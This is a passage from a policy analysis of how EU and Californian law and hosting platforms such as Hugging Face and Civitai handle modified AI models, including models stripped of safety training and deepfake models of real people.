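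The main objection to relying on compute is that a modification that uses little of it can still change a model's risks a great deal, as the removal of safety training shows. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

The same amount of compute can produce very different models. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training examples. Most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. These were small classifiers, far below the AI Act's thresholds, but they show that the amount of compute used in fine-tuning does not reliably predict the result, so someone has to test the resulting model.

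The Commission might reply that compute is only an indicator, and that the test is whether a change is significant. It could then treat someone who strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk as a provider, however little compute they used. But its FAQ describes a narrower rule, under which modifiers become providers when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ would reasonably think itself safe below that threshold.

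Many of the accounts that publish altered models may fall outside the rule anyway. Under the Act, putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the model is free. A hobbyist with no business may not meet that condition.

### Who answers below the threshold

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification that is too small to create a new provider. Orrick thinks they imply that the original provider is responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Commission's argument about foreseeability supports the same conclusion. If the original provider cannot foresee the effects of very large changes, it presumably should foresee those of smaller ones. For an open-weight model with systemic risk, the original provider would then have to assess before release what the model can do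 without its safety training.

The original provider has to keep its documentation up to date, but modifiers below the threshold have no duty to tell the provider anything. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts, but this would work only with known customers. An open-source provider that imposed such terms could also lose its exemption.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it, though a provider cannot recall copies of open weights that others have downloaded. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine over a modified model.

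### Rules that depend on use

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, takes on the provider's duties for that system, regardless of how much compute the change used. A firm that fine-tuned a chatbot on 50 million tokens of job applications and sold it to recruiters would therefore have extensive duties for the system, though none as the provider of a new model.

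These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them to 2027 and 2028 in a July 2026 amendment (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). But some transparency rules have been in force since August 2026, and these also apply regardless of compute. Users must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output in a way that software can detect. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

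Models and systems fall under separate rules, so it matters which of the two someone has changed. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and over 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, such as an interface. On that definition, fine-tuning changes the model but removing a separate filter changes only the system, so someone could make a product considerably more dangerous by removing its filter without coming under the one-third rule.

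Regulating AI according to its use suits firms that sell to a particular trade, because they have customers and a stated purpose. It works much less well for someone who uploads an altered general-purpose model for others to use as they like.

### How often people on Hugging Face mention the Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs that people on Hugging Face were responding to the AI Act. They collected the public models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications) created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched about 4.2 million cards (descriptive pages), a million discussions, and the titles and messages of more than 70 million recorded changes.

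Two people independently sorted every match into categories and then settled their disagreements. They discarded more than half, mostly because the search term "AIA" is also the language code for Arosi. That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 recorded changes.

| Where the Act appeared | Genuine mentions | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 1,012 | Claims about compliance or responsibility (955) |
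| Dataset cards | 211 | Claims about compliance or responsibility (116) |
| Space cards | 171 | Tools to help with compliance (75) |
| Discussions | 41 | Claims about compliance or responsibility (16) |
| Recorded changes | 132 | Claims about compliance or responsibility (63) |

Only about one model card in 2,000 mentions the Act. Those that do usually contain a sentence or two asserting that the model complies or that its users are responsible for complying, with little explanation of how. Nine cards contain a claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One owner treated 10^23 FLOP as the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, but the figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

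The community did very little policing. Discussions contained 15 complaints about alleged violations, but a single user had opened ten of them, and others reported three of those ten as spam. The Act did affect an original developer, since the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 explained in one discussion that they had deprecated both models partly to prepare for it.

Most of the models that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched probably have no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so their counts do not support their claim of a large gap in documented compliance that needs immediate action. The median downloaded model has 406 million parameters and would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Nearly all fine-tunes of larger models fall below the one-third threshold. A small developer who has never heard of the Act will usually publish the same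 model card as one who has read it and correctly concluded that it requires nothing.

The study is weak evidence about what small developers know, because it didn't separate them from large companies or fine-tunes from base models, and it covered only English text. It does show that the few people who mention the Act seldom explain how they comply, and that at least one confused the law with the guidelines.

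Many fine-tuners publish some documentation without being legally required to. Choi and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 popular fine-tuned language models, excluding the 100 most downloaded. Of the 198 that had a model card, 65% listed their training settings and 73% gave test scores, though software had generated half of the cards. None reported how often the training failed, even though the person who ran it was best placed to know.

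### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have put much more responsibility on the original developer. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

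The bill would have required the developer of an open-weight model to explain in its safety plan how it tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. But the shutdown requirement would have covered only copies the developer controlled, and the developer would not have been responsible for harm that its work had not materially enabled.

Like the Milan court's orders against fashion brands, the bill would have made one company answer for what others did. But a developer has little control over what others do with a model once it has published the weights, so the bill would have put nearly all its pressure on the decision to release them.

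The bill also needed a rule for when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* records that one draft drew the line at fine-tuning that used more than 25% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one-third threshold. The final bill used fixed amounts. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become a developer with duties of their own.

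The version of the bill that a California State Assembly committee analysed had a compute figure but no cost condition. The final text added the $10 million condition to the definitions of both a new developer and a fine-tuned derivative. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded almost every fine-tune on Hugging Face. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the developer's safety plan had to cover modifications of any size.

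No court had to resolve the point, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that thresholds based on cost and compute could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems.

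A year later Newsom signed SB 53. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) gives the text as enacted. The law applies to "frontier developers", those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same compute threshold as before. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them.

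This conflicts with the veto less than it seems to. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so it burdens companies less when the threshold covers a harmless model. But it does nothing about the smaller specialised models that worried Newsom. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

SB 53 also leaves out almost everyone who modifies a frontier model. The law defines a frontier model by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as cumulative, covering both the original training and later fine-tuning. But a firm counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A firm that adds a small fine-tune to someone else's frontier model uses far less, so the law places no duties on it.

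| | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above about 10^23 FLOP, with extra duties above 10^25 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| When a modifier takes on a developer's duties | When the change uses more than a third of the original compute | When fine-tuning uses at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and costs over $10 million | When the modifier's own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP |
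| Who answers for smaller changes | Probably the original provider | The original developer, in many cases | Nobody in particular |

The duty to report incidents is hard to apply to open-weight models. Critical incidents include unauthorised modifications of a frontier model's weights that lead to death or injury. If the licence lets anyone modify the model, a person who removes its safeguards has arguably done nothing unauthorised. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that the model helped to cause, but perhaps not a modification that led to one death.

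An older Californian law may apply to some fine-tuners whom SB 53 does not cover. According to the official summary printed with SB 53, developers of generative AI offered to Californians must publish information about their training data, and again for any "substantial modification". The summary includes no compute threshold. Customers could learn what went into a specialist's model, but the requirement wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous one.

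As of early December 2026, California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

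## Hosts as a point of control: Hugging Face and Civitai

European and Californian laws barely apply to people who make small changes to a model, but most of those people need somewhere to publish their versions. A host can delete a model or close an account without estimating training compute. Hugging Face, the largest host, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators, have restricted what people may share.

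### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

By September 2026, the Hugging Face Hub held more than 3 million models and over 200,000 companies used it, according to Jensen Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker that has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt or break into computer systems or to generate malicious code. It also bans sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. Uploaders must reduce the risks before they publish anything that others could use to make child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the policy. The company can remove content and close accounts at its discretion.

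The ban on attack tools depends on what a model was designed for, and the removal of its safety training doesn't prove that it was designed for attacks. A model that rarely refuses may help with an attack even if its maker intended it for something else. An uploader can also claim a more innocent purpose for the same weights.

Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that users can report a model, which opens a public discussion on the model's page. The security company Protect AI also scans models for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. Such a scan can catch a file that would harm the computer that loads it, but it can't show whether the model will help its user harm someone else.

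In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down one altered model, Stokel-Walker reports, but left up others that appear to break the same rule, including some from the same account. The company did not respond when asked why. It could easily have found more models to review, since over 6,500 on the site in July were tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported an earlier uneven removal, weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. The timing makes political pressure a possible explanation but doesn't prove it. The record shows that Hugging Face can remove a model when it chooses, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

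### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and not require users to have Nvidia hardware.

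The pledge is about commercial openness and leaves Nvidia free to moderate more strictly or more loosely. The announcement mentions safety only as one of several things Nvidia's engineers could help improve.

Regulators do not appear to have cleared Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face as of early December 2026. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the Hub to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia would own the site where its competitors' models appear beside the more than 500 it has published there itself. By late October the department had neither challenged the purchase nor made a "second request", the demand for information that begins a deeper review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Nvidia expects to complete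 the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The Hub already has a single owner, so the sale would mainly change the owner's interests. The owner can decide who may upload, which models people see first, and whether downloaders must identify themselves. It could also take an afternoon to close the few accounts that repackage most altered models. Nvidia has little commercial reason to do so, because it sells chips to people who run altered models as well as ordinary ones. But it has a much larger business than the current owner to protect from scandal, and it could easily afford more moderators.

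Whoever owns the Hugging Face Hub could not recall models that people have already downloaded, or remove anything from Alibaba's ModelScope or the registry from which many programs fetch altered models. The owner's power over uploaders depends on the Hub being the most convenient place to publish, so some would leave for another site if it became much stricter.

### Deepfake models on Civitai

Civitai is a better test of what a host can do, because it changed its rules abruptly in 2025, soon after researchers had counted the models there. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined models fine-tuned to produce images of a particular real person. The researchers used the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and generated no images for ethical reasons.

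They first collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. These 34,439 models had 14.9 million downloads in total, and four-fifths of them were tagged as LoRA add-ons. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The team then labelled by hand 15,349 versions of two families of open image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux.

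| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Made to depict a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux versions examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Made to depict a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the models that depicted real people depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

Hugging Face had the stricter rule at the time. Hawkins and colleagues quote its ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, and all 197 of the models they found there probably broke it. Civitai only prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context". The stricter rule may have contributed to Hugging Face's lower numbers, but so may the sites' different audiences. The samples also differ, since the researchers counted only LoRA add-ons on Civitai and used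 a different cut-off on each site to exclude unpopular models.

Civitai's rule applied only to the images on its site, so a model could stay up as long as its sample pictures were decent. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes how people downloaded one add-on that reproduced a woman's face and another that depicted a sexual act, then combined them on their own machines or on rented ones. Civitai hosted both add-ons but never saw the resulting images because people made them off the site.

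This is closer to a division of labour than anything in the trade in altered language models. One person supplied an add-on for the likeness, a stranger supplied one for the act, and the user combined them, as an *impannatore* combined the work of a spinner and a dyer. But the arrangement saved effort more than it made new things possible. Tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues cite suggest that training an add-on for a likeness takes as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Someone who could train that add-on could probably have trained the one for the act too.

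The supply of these models was also less concentrated than that of repackaged language models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. The most active account uploaded 975 of them, or under 3%, and half the accounts uploaded just one. Few people uploaded models for the tips, which totaled about $1,500, or about four cents a model.

Civitai did much better with a clear ban that it enforced before publication. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model designed to produce them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and removing five to ten models a month. This suggests that the thousands of celebrity models were there because Civitai allowed them, although the evidence doesn't show what people shared in private.

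### How payment companies changed the rules

Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML, which generated images for Civitai, had earlier dropped the site over its content, after 404 Media reported what images users were requesting. Civitai stayed open and kept its celebrity models.

Payment companies had more effect. In spring 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money on depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Even so, Civitai announced on 20 May that its card processor would stop serving it on the 23rd. The processor left a day early and without warning, according to an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23,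 2025* (2025).

On 22 May, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, however innocent. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier. The Take It Down Act gives websites that host users' content a duty to take material down, as Rosenfeld and Myers (2025) explain in *2025 Take It Down Act*. The law covers intimate images, but it is less clear how far it applies to model weights that can produce them.

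The law may have influenced the decision, but the payment companies had set the deadline. They succeeded because Civitai needed their services every day, which let them attach conditions. The Milan court succeeded with fashion brands for much the same reason. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July under the same pressure.

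Pressure from card companies would probably work less well on Hugging Face. Much of Civitai's income came from individuals paying by card, whereas Hugging Face has many corporate customers, who can pay by invoice. A card company would also find it hard to threaten a subsidiary of Nvidia.

### Where the removed models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich gave to 404 Media. That figure is consistent with the Oxford count, which would have reached about 46,000 by late May if people had kept uploading celebrity models at the late-2024 rate of nearly 2,400 a month. Not every such model carried the tag, so the actual total would have been higher.

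That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord when Civitai first mentioned pressure from its payment processor, and they sped up after the ban. The channel grew to hundreds of members, some of whom shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

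The archivists gave the copies names such as "Test model", so nobody searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would find one. A separate website indexed the copies. A user could enter a model's old name, its old address or its hash (an identifying string of characters computed from the model's file), and the site would show sample images and link to the copy.

The other 45,000 or so models are harder to trace. Their makers presumably still have many of them, and some may be on rival sites or in private channels. But others may be lost, because Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than the archivists expected. One archivist told Maiberg that they could not back up "many thousands" of them. A prolific maker of non-consensual images complained of being really affected by the removals.

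The ban reduced supply, at least for a while, and sudden removal worked better than removal with notice. No study appears to have measured whether people made fewer images afterwards.

The rescue was also the work of many people, who found and copied files, wrote tools and maintained an index. This makes it the best evidence so far that a community can keep a supply going after a control has succeeded. One person with enough storage could have saved the same files by starting early, but only if that person had known what was coming and which files to save. However, the host imposed this control, and the developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux had no part in it.

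Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copies. The outlet found no explicit ban on models of real people in the company's content policy, but Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a clause that seemed to ban them. The company may have changed the policy in between, or the two sources may have relied on different passages. In June 2026 Transformer, which publishes Stokel-Walker's reporting, found software on the Hub for making fake nude images of senior American political figures.

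### Proposed duties on hosts

The lightest duty for a host is to remove a model when somebody complains. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to have a procedure for this. The procedure relies on victims finding the model, though, and a woman has no way of knowing that a file called "Test model" reproduces her face.

Hosts could instead compare each upload with a shared list of hashes of models that other hosts have removed. 404 Media found the 5,000 copies by looking up Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models in the archivists' index, so Hugging Face could presumably have blocked the same files at upload. An uploader can get past this check by changing one byte, which alters the hash. But the modified copy would no longer match the index either, so the archivists would have more work to do.

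Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts go further by banning repeat offenders and requiring evidence of consent before publishing any model that depicts a person. A consent rule would also apply to satire. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, who is unlikely to consent. The rule would be hard to enforce for private people, since software that recognises film stars can't recognise somebody's classmate, and an uploader can claim that the face is invented.

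Altered language models raise a different problem, because many of their users have lawful reasons for wanting them. Scientists who study safeguards, for example, need models without them. Andrew Arditi, a researcher who helped discover how to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about whether hosts should allow altered models.

Hugging Face could afford to check the Hub for altered models, despite the number it hosts. Suppose that about 12,000 of the Hub's 3 million models are altered, and that software can tell altered models from ordinary ones with 99% accuracy. It would correctly flag nearly all of the 12,000 and wrongly flag about 30,000 others, so deleting everything it flagged would mostly hurt people who had uploaded ordinary models. Checking all 42,000 by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 7,000 hours, or about a year's work for four people. Hugging Face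 would still have to decide what the reviewers should allow.

Restricting access may be a better remedy than deletion. The Hub already lets uploaders require people to accept conditions before downloading a model, and a host could require a verified identity for the most capable altered models. Security researchers would accept the delay, though it might deter casual users. Anyone who passed the check could republish the files elsewhere, so the restriction would slow a model's spread but not prevent it.

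Payment companies are poor substitutes for rules of this kind. Unlike a legislature, they don't have to define what they ban. They also offer no hearing and needn't distinguish between harm and embarrassment. Civitai's ban covered a fan's drawing of Indiana Jones because a real actor, Harrison Ford, played him. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes the same payment companies forcing game shops to remove work that had harmed nobody.

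Hugging Face could also meet any legal duty more easily than a small site could. Civitai blocked all visitors from Britain, including illustrators, because of the UK's Online Safety Act. If small hosts give up, the largest host gains more of the power that worries the Justice Department.

### Companies that run models for others

A company that runs a model on its own machines receives every request, while a host that only stores files can't see what people do with them. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* explains that OctoML generated the pictures from prompts that Civitai's users typed. OctoML could therefore filter the prompts or refuse to serve the site.

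Developers also have some influence over hosts. In July 2025 Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, changed its usage policy to prohibit sexually explicit images. Civitai then withdrew Stability AI's core models from the Civitai image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Licence terms worked quickly on Civitai, a visible business that was running the models itself. They do little against anonymous uploaders, and they did not stop people who had the weights on their own computers from using them as before.

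Governments could require these companies to know who their large customers are, to screen requests for serious crimes, and to refuse to run models with their safeguards removed unless the customer has a good reason. The value of these requirements depends on the size of the model. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 need a company to run it for them. An image generator works on a gaming computer, so the requirements would affect people who rent a machine to make deepfakes but not people who use their own.

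Screening reduces privacy. Harvey's customers, for example, would object to a computing company reading their files. Automated checks that keep no records would reduce the problem but catch less. A service could also move to a country without a duty to screen, though it would then find it harder to take card payments.

None of these measures affects people who train and run models privately. That may be the usual way to make deepfakes of people who aren't famous, since hosts are unlikely to have a ready-made model of the victim. Hawkins and colleagues therefore think their count is only a small part of the total. Laws against making the images apply wherever the computer is, but police can enforce them only if they find out about the images.

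Control at the host can still be useful. The celebrity models on Civitai had about 5,300 downloads for every person who uploaded one. Training a model may take 15 minutes, but most people evidently preferred to download someone else's.

### Users who do not make the rules

Hosts provide common services, as a district's shared institutions did, but give users no say in the rules. Hugging Face called itself a "community-driven platform" in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). But its policy lets it moderate further kinds of content as it sees fit, and ConductAtlas notes that users accept a change if they keep using the site for ten days after it. By Huang's account, the sale began when one of the founders came to him. Civitai's users learned of their ban as it was taking effect.

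A vote might not have produced stricter rules. Unlike the small employers who accepted a wage floor in the Italian districts, an uploader of celebrity models gains nothing from other uploaders' restraint, and the women who would benefit are not members. The limit had to come from outside, and some users organised against it. Their archive had a meeting place, shared tools and an index that they ran themselves, and in those respects it resembled a district's institutions more than either host did.
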